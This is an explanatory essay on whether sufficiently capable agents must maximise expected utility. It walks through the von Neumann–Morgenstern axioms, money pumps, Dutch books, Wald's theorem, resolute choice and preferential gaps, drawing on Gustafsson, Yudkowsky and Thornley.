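# The dominated-strategy argument for utility functions, and the objection that goals for new things are abstract

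## Goals, preferences and utility functions

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on what it should choose. One of its main tools is the utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. According to the dominated-strategy argument, an agent whose choices do not maximise the expectation of some such number may end up on a course of action that is worse for it than another it could have taken, so capable agents will have goals that a utility function can express. On this view, the goal "find a cure for this disease" comes down to a number that the agent tries to make as large as possible. *galatea and the windup toy*, a post on LessWrong (a discussion site for writing about rationality and AI), objects that nobody can point to a thing that does not yet exist. One can only describe it through other concepts and wait for something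 to fit. The post's example is "a theory of quantum gravity", which describes a role in physics that some theory might one day fill, rather than naming an actual theory. "A cure for this disease" seems to work the same way. Whether the two views contradict each other depends on what it means to call a goal a quantity.

### Outcomes, gambles and preferences

An outcome is one way for things to turn out, described fully enough to include everything the agent cares about. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* includes this condition in its definition of a final outcome. Many natural descriptions don't meet it. "The trial finds a cure" is not yet an outcome for a laboratory director who also cares what the drug will cost and whether the laboratory survives the expense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a bathing suit, which is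 worth more at the beach than at the tennis courts, so the outcome must be "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" rather than just "I have a bathing suit." The outcome space is the set of all outcomes the agent has preferences over.

A gamble attaches probabilities to outcomes. A drug trial with a 30 per cent chance of a cure and a 70 per cent chance of nothing is a gamble. A certainty is also a gamble, with all the probability on one outcome. Gambles can have other gambles as prizes (abramdemski, *VNM Theorem*). Suppose a ticket gives a 40 per cent chance of a banana and a 60 per cent chance of a coin toss between a million dollars and death. Multiplying the probabilities shows that the ticket gives a 40 per cent chance of a banana, 30 per cent of the money and 30 per cent of death.

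A preference relation is an agent's ranking of outcomes or gambles, two at a time. Decision theorists usually define it using the notion "at least as good as". An agent prefers B to A if it holds B to be at least as good as A, but not A at least as good as B. If it holds each to be at least as good as the other, it is indifferent. If it holds neither, it has no ranking of the pair, which differs from indifference. Many economists take preferences to be nothing more than dispositions to choose, while most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, take them to be judgements that explain choices. An agent that has to pick something therefore ranks every pair it meets on the economists' view, but on the philosophers' view it can pick without having ranked anything.

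A utility function is easy to find when outcomes are certain. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam can assign them utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 7 and −5, because only the order matters. For gambles, the order is not enough, because the agent ranks options by their expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The formula is EU(A) = Σ P(o) × U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o of option A. The encyclopedia's entry on expected utility gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella.

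| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 |

Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it has an expected utility of 5 whatever the weather, so the walker should take it. If the utilities were instead 2 for wet, 4 for encumbered and 8 for free, the three outcomes would still rank in the same order. But taking the umbrella would then have an expected utility of 4, and leaving it would have 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

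The two sets differ in the spacing of their utilities, which represents the risks the agent would accept. In the first set, "encumbered" is halfway between the worst outcome and the best, so the walker will risk a soaking only if the chance of a dry day is above 50 per cent. In the second set, it is only a third of the way up, so a 40 per cent chance is enough.

Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 that one can run this backwards to measure utilities. Suppose we offer the holidaymaker a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until the lottery is exactly as attractive as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The endpoints are arbitrary. If we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 instead, Bangkok is at 4. We convert between the two scales by a multiplication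 and an addition (here u′ = 4u + 1), as we do between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and every choice comes out the same on both. So no outcome has an absolute utility, and one agent's 0.75 cannot be meaningfully compared with another's. Two people can share all these preferences even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

A strategy is a plan for what the agent will do at every choice it may face. "Fund a small trial, expand it if the first patients improve, stop if they don't" is a strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available one is at least as good for the agent in every case and better in some. Suppose the director can keep a copy of the trial's samples in a second freezer at no cost or trouble. If the first freezer keeps working, the copy makes no difference, and if it breaks down, the copy saves the trial. So the plan with two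 freezers dominates the plan with one. A strategy isn't dominated just because bad luck makes it turn out badly. The walker who leaves the umbrella and gets wet didn't choose a dominated option, because leaving it would have been better on a dry day.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The holiday measurement took it for granted that the agent values a lottery at its expected utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern (1944) removed that assumption. They began from bare preferences over gambles and asked which preferences behave as if there were a utility function behind them. Their setting is a finite set of outcomes together with every gamble one can build from those outcomes, and they imposed four conditions, or axioms:

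- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this remains so after one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third gamble C. Whatever two gambles have in common drops out of the comparison.
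- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent considers one gamble at least as good as another exactly when the first gamble's expected utility is at least as high. The preferences determine this function except for its scale and zero point, which can be chosen freely, as in the holiday example.

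This works roughly as follows. Suppose Cardiff is the best outcome and Amsterdam the worst. Continuity guarantees that for every other outcome, the agent finds some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam equally good. The chance of Cardiff in that lottery becomes the outcome's utility. Independence then lets us replace any outcome inside a gamble with its matching lottery. Bangkok's matching lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, so an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam becomes a 3/8 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. Every gamble reduces in this way to a single chance of Cardiff, which is its expected utility. Preferences must also be complete and transitive to be represented by numbers, because any two numbers are either equal or one is greater, and "greater than" never forms a cycle.

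People do not always satisfy these axioms, even on reflection. The standard counterexample to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. One ticket is drawn at random from a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever happens, and the other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 now pay nothing under either option. Many people then switch to the chance of $2,500. This switch violates independence, because the only change was to a part that the two options share. No utility function fits both preferences. With the utility of $0 set at zero, the first requires 0.34 × U($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × U($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller.

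Continuity looks doubtful when one of the outcomes is terrible. Many people would say that no probability of death, however small, is worth accepting for $10. Yet as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a small risk of death. Critics of completeness ask why an agent should be able to rank, say, two more literate people in the world against two more people who reach the age of sixty.

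The theorem does not settle any of these arguments, because it assumes the axioms. It does not involve trades or sequences of choices, and it does not show what happens to an agent that breaks one of the four axioms. If someone has the Allais preferences, the theorem implies only that no utility function represents those preferences, which leaves open whether the person is worse off. Showing that violators lose something takes separate arguments, usually money pumps (series of trades that leave an agent paying for what it could have kept for free), which is why Gustafsson takes the axioms one at a time. People often mistakenly cite the theorem as proof that violators lose something.

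The setting is also narrower than most real decisions because the probabilities of the gambles are given, as in roulette. A medical researcher is not given the probability that a compound will work. Leonard Savage (1954) extended the approach to such cases, using more demanding axioms from which both a utility function and a set of probabilities can be derived. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern, he took the set of possible outcomes as given.

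### Three readings of "a maximised quantity"

With the theorem in hand, one can say "the agent's goal is a quantity that it maximises" and mean at least three things.

The weakest claim is that the agent's choices fit some utility function. Such an agent is an as-if maximiser, and the theorem proves this much for any agent that satisfies the axioms. The claim concerns only the pattern of the choices, whatever produces them. For the walker with utilities of 0, 5 and 10, if the probability of rain is p, leaving the umbrella is worth 10 × (1 − p) and taking it is worth 5, so taking it is better whenever p is above one half. A second walker has never assigned a number to anything and simply takes the umbrella when rain is more likely than not. The two make the same choice whenever one option is better, so the utility function describes both of them, although only the first has it in mind.

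That walker is an explicit maximiser, an agent that contains a representation of a utility function and chooses by computing with it. Another would be a program that stores a number for each outcome, multiplies by the probabilities and picks the option with the highest total. This is a stronger claim than the first reading, because although an agent that computes correctly will make choices that fit its function, such choices do not show that it computed anything. Several philosophers have made this point, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises roughly as saying that an agent that can be represented with a utility function need not have one. The same preferences can also be represented as those of an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability and which does not maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*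 accepts that the inference from preferences to a real utility function is not logically valid, but leans towards making it, on the ground that the expected-utility description best explains such preferences. That may be reasonable for a particular agent whose workings are partly known, but it is an extra step that needs evidence beyond the theorem.

On the third reading, the agent wants more of some countable thing. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only aim is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. This reading claims not only that the agent computes with a utility function, but also that the function rises with a count of objects in the world. The four axioms don't require the second claim, because they constrain only how preferences relate to one another. An agent can satisfy all four while caring about its child's life or about giving its money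 away.

Preferring more paperclips to fewer does not determine how an agent will gamble. Daniel Bernoulli noted in 1738 that paying 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 could be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper, because each further ducat is worth less to someone who has more of them. An agent could value paperclips in the same way. If its utility is the square root of the number of paperclips, a certain 9,000 has a utility of about 95, while an even chance of 20,000 or none has an expected utility of about 71. The agent maximises expected utility rather than the expected number of paperclips, so it takes the 9,000 even though the gamble yields 10,000 on average.

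The critic's posts do not distinguish between these readings. The first, *a semiotic critique of the orthogonality thesis*, suggests that the paperclip maximiser could store its goal as a specification such as "by time Y, more paperclips will be produced than at time X". One extra paperclip would satisfy that as well as a billion would, so it is a condition to meet rather than a count to maximise. The second, *the impossibility of a rational intelligence optimizer*, says that valuing human life as a first-order sign (one tied directly to the thing it names) essentially means valuing a global population counter. This is the third reading, and the critic has a good objection to anyone who holds it. But a utility function need not contain a counter. It could give 1 to every outcome in which doctors can cure the disease and 0 to all others. Its expectation is then the probability of a cure, so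 an agent that maximises it will choose a research programme with a 30 per cent chance of success over one with a 20 per cent chance, without wanting to accumulate anything.

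## The argument from dominated strategies

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links four axioms to a utility function, but it gives an agent no reason to obey the axioms. Defenders of the dominated-strategy argument try to supply one: an agent that breaks the axioms will, in some situation, throw away something it wants. EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, criticises the argument and states it roughly like this:

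1. Unless an agent's choices fit the maximisation of expected utility, the agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So the choices of sufficiently capable agents will fit the maximisation of expected utility.

The conclusion is about agents that act as if they maximise utility, whatever goes on inside them. "Liable" means only that there is at least one possible situation in which the agent would follow a dominated strategy, and the agent may never meet that situation. For the conclusion to follow, premise 2 must also cover every possible situation. A commenter on EJT's post imagines a very powerful AI that obeys the axioms except on one tiny matter that never comes up. No utility function represents its preferences exactly, yet it never loses anything. Such an AI would still be close to a maximiser for most purposes,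 so this gap matters mainly if the conclusion has to be exact. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales considers the separate question of whether artificial general intelligence will in fact avoid dominated strategies. Premise 1 belongs to decision theory and has a longer history.

### From bets to artificial agents

Frank Ramsey, in the 1926 essay that also proposed measuring utilities, noticed that a person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets, now called a Dutch book, that loses money however things turn out. Bruno de Finetti had the same idea independently in the 1930s. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gives an example with apples. Someone thinks a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and a 70 per cent chance of landing tails. We ask them for one apple, and offer 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads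 and 0.8 apples if it lands tails. They value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept, and they end up with 0.8 apples either way. If their probabilities added up to only 0.9, they would make the opposite mistake and refuse to swap one apple for a guaranteed 1.1, which they would value at 0.99.

Dutch books constrain only beliefs. In 1955, Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first well-known money pump, which targets preferences. Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with a version of their story. A candidate is offered a full professorship at $5,000. He would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much higher. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it is more prestigious for only slightly less money. But he prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship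 for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the candidate has his original contract back and has lost $60.

Steve Omohundro applied the argument to artificial agents. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he set out to derive expected utility from an agent's lack of "vulnerabilities" instead of from axioms. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he described vulnerabilities as flaws that make a system lose resources without benefit. EJT traces premise 1 to the 2007 paper and finds that the paper's derivation ignores completeness and continuity. Omohundro's argument for independence is a simpler variant of one by Green (1987), who had assumed all the other axioms.

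Yudkowsky's essay has since become the usual reference. He presents its examples as part of a large family of "coherence theorems", and admits in a footnote that none of them is a proof. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* applies the name to two sorts of result. Some are meant to show that an agent without a consistent ordering of its preferences must be following dominated strategies. Others, like the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, show only that beliefs or choices with certain properties match a certain mathematical structure. EJT objects that people cite the structural results as if they established premise 1. He argues that no theorem on the usual lists establishes it, and that the money pumps that might do so need assumptions about how agents choose. Those assumptions differ from one axiom to the next.

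### Preferences that go round in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The toppings are Yudkowsky's. The agent starts with a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. It then pays a penny to swap the pineapple for onion, and another to swap the onion for mushroom. It now has the slice it started with and three fewer pennies. If it had refused every trade, it would have the same slice and three more pennies, so its strategy is dominated.

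The pump works only if the agent cares enough about each swap to pay for it. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up at least some tiny amount to get the one they prefer. The agent must also value what it pays with, whether pennies or something else. In a version by Omohundro, which Arbital repeats, someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland, and wastes a lot of money on taxis. Any of the six consistent ways to order three toppings without ties would prevent the loss, so these examples don't show which preference the agent should drop.

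An agent that knows all three offers in advance will not lose three pennies if it reasons backwards. It knows that if it held the onion slice, it would swap it for mushroom. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave it with mushroom, and it prefers the pineapple it would already be holding, so it plans to refuse that trade. The first trade is then a simple purchase of pineapple for a penny. The agent prefers pineapple to mushroom, so it buys the pineapple and stops. It has paid for something it did not already have, so it has not been money-pumped.

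Gustafsson accepts this objection and rearranges the offers. The agent again holds the mushroom slice and knows all the offers in advance. The seller first offers to go away for a penny. If the agent refuses, the seller offers a free swap of mushroom for onion. If the agent refuses that too, the seller offers a free swap of mushroom for pineapple. Accepting any offer ends the bargaining.

The agent would accept the pineapple if it were offered. Refusing the onion would therefore leave it with pineapple, so it would take the onion. This means that refusing to pay the seller at the start would leave it with onion. It prefers mushroom to onion by more than a penny, so it pays the seller a penny to go away. It ends up with the mushroom slice it began with and a penny less, although it could have kept both by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson calls this the Upfront Money Pump. With a longer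 series of offers, the loss can exceed $1,000,000, provided that the agent's preferences stay the same when every option comes with the same extra sum of money.

Ending the bargaining at once also addresses a worry about reasoning backwards. An agent that predicts its own later choices normally has to trust that it would choose sensibly even after doing something foolish, and that trust may be misplaced. In the Upfront Money Pump, each choice that the reasoning recommends is the agent's last, so the agent only has to trust itself as long as it has made no mistakes.

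The agent might still escape if we describe its outcomes more finely. Perhaps it minds paying for mushroom when it could have had mushroom for free, and so prefers the onion. Gustafsson replies that if we allow every such redescription, no series of choices could ever count against any axiom. He would treat two outcomes as different only if an agent could rationally care about the difference. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog post about his book, answers that a traveller who keeps moving from city to city may want the journeys rather than any of the cities, so the taxi fares buy something the traveller wants. This is a fair point, but it means only that the traveller's preferences over journeys were never circular. We cannot tell from the trades alone whether anyone has pumped an agent, because we first have to settle what its outcomes are.

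Other critics say that money pumps prove too much. Suppose a seller makes an endless series of offers, each adding a little to the agent's money, but takes everything back, plus a fee, if the agent never stops accepting. Each acceptance looks like an improvement, but an agent that accepts every offer loses money. Gustafsson answers that rationality cannot require an agent with foresight to accept them all. If it did, the agent would see that accepting the first offer leads to the fee, and would refuse it. But wherever the agent stops, it would have done better to stop one offer later, so every sensible strategy is dominated, even for an agent with impeccable preferences. Gustafsson therefore counts it as irrational to pay for something one could have kept for free, but not to forgo a sure gain. Premise 2 needs a similar restriction, since no agent, however capable, could avoid dominated strategies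 in this case.

### The hospital budget

An agent can also waste resources without going round in a circle. Yudkowsky takes his example from an experiment published in 2000, in which a hospital administrator called Robert could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Most subjects were angry with Robert for even considering the question. Yudkowsky gives him a budget of $100,000,000 and a long list of options, including these:

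| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train nurses in hygiene when inserting central lines | $10,000 | 100 (expected) | $100 |
| Buy a dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
| Pay for the boy's liver | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

Suppose that Robert cares only about how many lives he saves. If he pays for the liver but turns down the dialysis machine, he is spending $1,000,000 on one life while refusing to spend $33,000 on another. By buying the machine instead of the liver, he would save two more people and have $900,000 left over. If he saves as many lives as the budget allows, we can find a price, say $500,000 per life, such that he takes the options that cost less per life and rejects those that cost more. He need not have this price in mind. If the list has no options between $500,000 and $600,000 per life, and he accepts everything below that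 range and rejects everything above it, any price within the range describes his choices equally well.

Large options cause exceptions. Robert cannot afford a programme that saves 100,000 people for $200,000,000, although it costs only $2,000 per life. If he has $4,000,000 left, he cannot pay $5,000,000 to save 15 people, so he may do best by spending the $4,000,000 to save 8, even though this costs more per life.

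He may also value some lives more than others. Suppose he moves $100,000 from saving eight 70-year-olds to saving two children. This saves six fewer people, but it makes sense if he values a child as much as five 70-year-olds. Now suppose that elsewhere in the budget he twice gives up saving one child to save two 70-year-olds. Together, the three decisions save the same number of children as before and four fewer 70-year-olds. The first decision makes sense only if a child is worth at least four 70-year-olds to him, and the other two only if a child is worth no more than two. He would have done better to leave the money where it was, however he weighs the two groups, as long as he wants to save people in both.

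Yudkowsky concludes that if no set of relative values fits Robert's choices, he could have saved more people in some group without losing anyone in another. Equivalently, a budget that no other budget dominates will maximise a weighted sum, w₁ × (children saved) + w₂ × (older patients saved), for some choice of weights. To see why, we can plot every affordable budget as a point, with children saved on one axis and older patients saved on the other. If the points fill a region whose outer edge never bends inwards, then at any undominated point we can lay a ruler against the edge so that no affordable budget lies beyond it. The ruler's slope gives the relative weights.

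The edge has this shape if the region is convex, meaning that Robert can mix any two budgets by dividing his money between them. If he can't, the conclusion may fail. Suppose his only possible budgets save ten children, ten older patients, or four of each. Neither of the first two budgets dominates the third. But no weights make the third the best choice, because its weighted sum is at most eight times the larger weight, while one of the other budgets scores ten times that weight. Robert can still choose the third because he wants to help both groups, and he wastes nothing by doing so.

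If he could split the money and save five of each, he would have no reason to settle for four. A coin toss between the two extreme budgets saves five of each only on average. Whichever way the coin lands, he saves ten people from one group and nobody from the other. The toss is better than saving four of each only for someone who already values gambles by their averages, and the argument was supposed to give us a reason to value them that way.

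Even when suitable weights exist, they describe Robert's choices at only one budget. He might care less about each additional child as he saves more children. If his budget doubled, he would then trade children against older patients at a different rate, without losing anything by it. His choices could still fit a utility function, but not a fixed price per child.

### The complete class theorem

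In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proved a result with the same geometry for choices under uncertainty. Yudkowsky regards this, the complete class theorem, as the real argument for expected utility, though he says he does not know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. A small example shows the main idea. A doctor does not know which of two infections a patient has, and can give one of three drugs:

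| | Infection 1 | Infection 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 4 | 0 |
| Drug Y | 0 | 4 |
| Drug Z | 1 | 1 |

Neither X nor Y dominates Z, because Z is better than X against infection 2 and better than Y against infection 1. But the doctor could toss a coin to choose between X and Y. This even mixture has an expected payoff of 2 whichever infection the patient has, so it dominates Z. Z is also never the best choice, whatever the probability of infection 1. If that probability is p, then X is worth 4p, Y is worth 4(1 − p), and Z is worth 1. At least one of X and Y is always worth 2 or more.

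If Z's payoff rises to 3 against both infections, neither drug dominates it any more, nor does any mixture of the two. Z is also then the best choice whenever p is between 1/4 and 3/4. Wald's theorem generalises this result. If there are finitely many states and options, and the agent can randomise, a strategy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected payoff for some set of positive probabilities. A strategy can include instructions such as "run a test, and give X if it comes back positive". An undominated strategy therefore responds to evidence just as if the agent had begun with some probabilities and updated them by Bayes' rule.

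But the theorem starts with numerical payoffs, so it yields probabilities and not utilities. EJT points out that it assumes complete and transitive preferences. It also assumes that the agent values gambles at their expected payoff, which means the payoffs are already utilities. If they were dollars, the coin toss would pay $4 half the time and nothing the other half, and a cautious person could sensibly prefer Z's certain $1, even though the toss has an expected payoff of $2. So Wald's theorem gives an agent with utilities a reason to act as if it had probabilities too, but it doesn't show that an agent needs utilities in the first place.

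Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone, but even in his framework, maximising expected utility does not always rule out dominated choices. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) describes how. The framework can include an event that has a positive probability but divides into infinitely many parts, each with probability zero. Suppose two acts differ only on this event, and the second has a better outcome in every part, by amounts of utility that shrink towards zero. The two acts have the same expected utility, because only finitely many parts have an improvement above any given size, and those parts together still have probability zero. A maximiser could therefore choose the worse act. *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a post from April 2026, uses a result of this kind against the claim that maximising expected utility protects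 agents from exploitation. The construction needs infinitely many states, so it does not affect the doctor's choice.

### The Allais choices as a money pump

Wald's theorem assumes utilities, so it can't be used against agents that violate independence. Yudkowsky instead builds a money pump from a version of the Allais choices. Most people prefer a certain $1,000,000 to a 90 per cent chance of $5,000,000. Most people also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5,000,000 to a 50 per cent chance of $1,000,000. But the second choice is the first preceded by a coin toss, in which heads means that the player gets nothing. As with the numbered tickets, no utility function fits both preferences.

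An agent with these preferences has a switch that sets its prize to either a certain million or a 90 per cent chance of five million. The switch starts on the certain million. Someone will toss a coin. On heads the agent gets nothing, and on tails it gets whatever the switch is set to. Before the toss, the agent prefers the chance of five million, so it pays a penny to move the switch. The coin lands tails. The agent now prefers the certain million, so it pays another penny to move the switch back. If it had never touched the switch, it would have the same million and two more pennies. If the coin had landed heads, it would have won nothing and still lost the first penny.

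The agent might value certainty for its own sake. Yudkowsky agrees that certainty helps people plan, but here there is only a minute to plan in. He also agrees that feeling certain can be worth something, and that an agent that cares about such feelings does not fit the expected-utility formalism. He doubts, though, that a minute of that feeling is worth giving up a good chance of another four million. He thinks the agent should ask whether the extra four million would improve its life by at least one ninth as much as the first million. If so, it should take the chance of five million in both choices, and if not, in neither.

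An agent with foresight avoids this pump too, because it will not pay to move the switch if it expects to move it back. Gustafsson's version of the pump starts with the switch on the chance of five million, where the agent wants it before the toss. The agent knows that if the coin lands tails, someone will offer to move the switch to the certain million for free, and it will accept. So if it does nothing now, it really has a 50 per cent chance of a million. It therefore pays a penny to lock the switch in place. This leaves it with the chances it started with, which it could have kept for free by leaving the switch alone throughout.

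Agents that dislike unknown probabilities can lose money in a similar way. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. His agent prefers a $100 bet on red to the same bet on black or on yellow, even when black and yellow come with a two-penny bonus. It can wait for a coin toss and then choose a colour. Or it can immediately accept a bet, with a one-penny bonus, that pays $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. This bet has a known one-third chance of winning.

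The agent's best plan is to wait for the coin to land, then bet on black after heads and on yellow after tails. This wins in the same cases as the immediate bet and always pays a penny more. But the agent foresees that once the coin has landed, it will not want to bet on a colour with an unknown chance and will choose red instead. It therefore takes the immediate bet and is a penny worse off whatever happens.

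These pumps do not quite establish all of the axioms. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs a stronger form of independence than the switch example supports, and Gustafsson has to assume completeness and transitivity to reach it. For continuity, he has only something close to a money pump. Someone who will not accept any risk of sudden death for the sake of a second candy bar would pay a fixed sum to remove such a risk, however small it was. The buyer still gets a tiny reduction in risk for the money, and Gustafsson admits that paying may be less clearly irrational in such a case.

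### Resolute choice

The agents with the switch and the urn lose a penny because they expect to abandon the plan they like best. Edward McClennen (1990) proposed that an agent could keep to that plan, and called this resolute choice. A resolute agent with the Allais preferences leaves the switch on the chance of five million. When the coin lands tails, it still does not move the switch, even though it would take the certain million if that were the only choice it faced. The agent will not follow a dominated strategy as long as it never ranks a dominated plan above the plan that dominates it. Yet no utility function fits all its choices. If agents can be resolute in this way, premise 1 is false.

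The agent does have to give up a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. According to this principle, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. The resolute agent's choice after tails depends on a plan it made earlier, when heads was still possible. Jaffray is willing to give up the principle. He treats resolute choice as cooperation between an agent's earlier and later selves, who share many interests and cannot hide their intentions from each other.

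He also looks for a practical way to do it, because comparing every possible plan at the start soon becomes unmanageable. One modest rule is to make only moves that belong to at least one undominated strategy. This prevents money pumps, but the agent may still combine moves from several undominated strategies into a dominated one. Jaffray's more demanding procedure begins with several sets of positive probabilities and finds the strategy that maximises the expected payoff for each set. The agent then works backwards through these strategies and chooses among them by its own standard. The result is always undominated. By Wald's theorem, each decision taken alone therefore looks like that of an agent maximising expected payoff, but the agent may seem to use different probabilities in different decisions.

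Gustafsson argues that resolute choice loses its appeal once we ask how an agent would manage it. If the agent leaves the switch alone after tails against its own preference, it chooses something it considers worse all things considered, because its outcomes were supposed to include everything it cares about. The plan made sense before the toss because the agent liked the alternative plan less, but after tails the alternative is a certain million, which it likes more. If the agent instead changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, it avoids the loss only by giving up the preferences that the pump was meant to discredit. If adopting the plan makes the agent unable to move the switch, then binding itself is an extra option that the original problem did not contain. We can attach a large enough penalty to that option that the agent will turn it down and be open to the pump again.

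Resolute agents might instead care about keeping to their plans. Gustafsson replies that this concern should then appear in the description of the outcomes, like any other preference, and that it is irrational. Once the coin has landed, the agent's reasons for adopting the plan have lapsed, and in his view having made the plan gives it no new reason to follow it. He compares a wish not to have been pumped to worrying about a sunk cost. A milder kind of resolute agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. This milder resoluteness does not prevent the switch, because after tails the agent prefers to deviate. It matters more for agents that cannot rank their options.

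These replies are convincing only to someone who already finds separability plausible. If only the options still open can give an agent a reason, then an old plan cannot. *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects separability because agents need to violate it to succeed in some decision problems. A standard example is a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver who is good at reading people will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him when they arrive. Once she is in town, she gains nothing by paying. If she considers only the options still open to her, she will not pay, so the driver leaves her behind. A defender of separability can answer that it is rational for her to become someone who pays, even though the payment itself is irrational.

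Who is right about this may not matter for the argument about capable agents. EJT notes that Gustafsson is trying to show what rationality requires, whereas the dominated-strategy argument is about what artificial agents will do. The dominated-strategy argument therefore has to assume instead that capable agents' choices will not depend on parts of the decision tree they can no longer reach. But a developer could build an agent that makes a plan at the start and then carries it out, and that agent would keep its penny whether or not its later choices were rational.

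## Agents that cannot rank every pair of options

Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent can rank every pair of options. If an agent can leave a pair unranked without losing anything, no utility function represents its preferences, and these pumps may not work against it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (EJT) made this the main point of *There are no coherence theorems* (2023).

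### What the cited theorems cover

Thornley reviewed the results that people usually cite for premise 1, the claim that non-maximisers are liable to pursue dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not show that an agent loses anything by breaking the axioms, and neither does Savage's theorem or a similar one by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey.

Cox's theorem and Dutch book arguments concern only beliefs. Cox's theorem shows that if an agent's degrees of belief meet certain conditions, they have the same structure as probabilities. One kind of Dutch book argument also covers how an agent revises its beliefs in response to new evidence. Someone whose beliefs meet all these conditions could still have no ranking of two jobs. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete preferences.

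A defender of premise 1 could still try to combine one of these theorems with a separate argument for completeness, and the best candidate is another money pump.

### Preferential gaps

Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways, only one of which is indifference, and that we can tell them apart by slightly improving one option. This is a reply to the view that completeness needs no argument if preferences are only dispositions to choose. On that view, an agent that reliably chooses the same one of two options prefers it, and an agent that sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other must be indifferent.

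Someone who only wants money is indifferent between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills. If we add a dollar to one pot, they will take that one. Suppose a graduate cannot decide between becoming an accountant and becoming a musician. An extra dollar on the accountant's salary probably won't settle the matter, although the graduate would prefer accountancy with the extra dollar to accountancy without it. If the graduate had been indifferent between accountancy and music, anything better than accountancy would also have been better than music. The graduate therefore has a preferential gap between the two careers rather than being indifferent.

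A utility function can't represent these preferences. It would have to give music the same number as both accountancy and better-paid accountancy. The two accountancy jobs would then have equal numbers, but the graduate prefers the better-paid one.

Thornley describes one way such a gap could arise. The graduate cares about love and money but has only a rough idea of how to trade one against the other. Love might deserve anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent of the weight.

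| | Love | Money | Value if love has weight 0.4 | Value if love has weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountancy | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Better-paid accountancy | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Music | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The graduate prefers one career to another only if it does at least as well at both weights and better at one of them. Better-paid accountancy passes this test against accountancy, but neither passes it against music. A big enough pay rise would settle the choice, because accountancy would be better than music at both weights if it scored more than 15 on money. So an agent with gaps doesn't have to turn down enormous improvements, although Thornley notes that some gaps might remain however large the improvement.

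### A money pump for gaps

The graduate has been offered the better-paid accountancy job. An agency offers to swap it for the music job, and then to swap the music job for the ordinary accountancy job. The graduate has no preference against either swap, so might accept both and end up with a job they like less than the one they had at the start. Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this form in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book.

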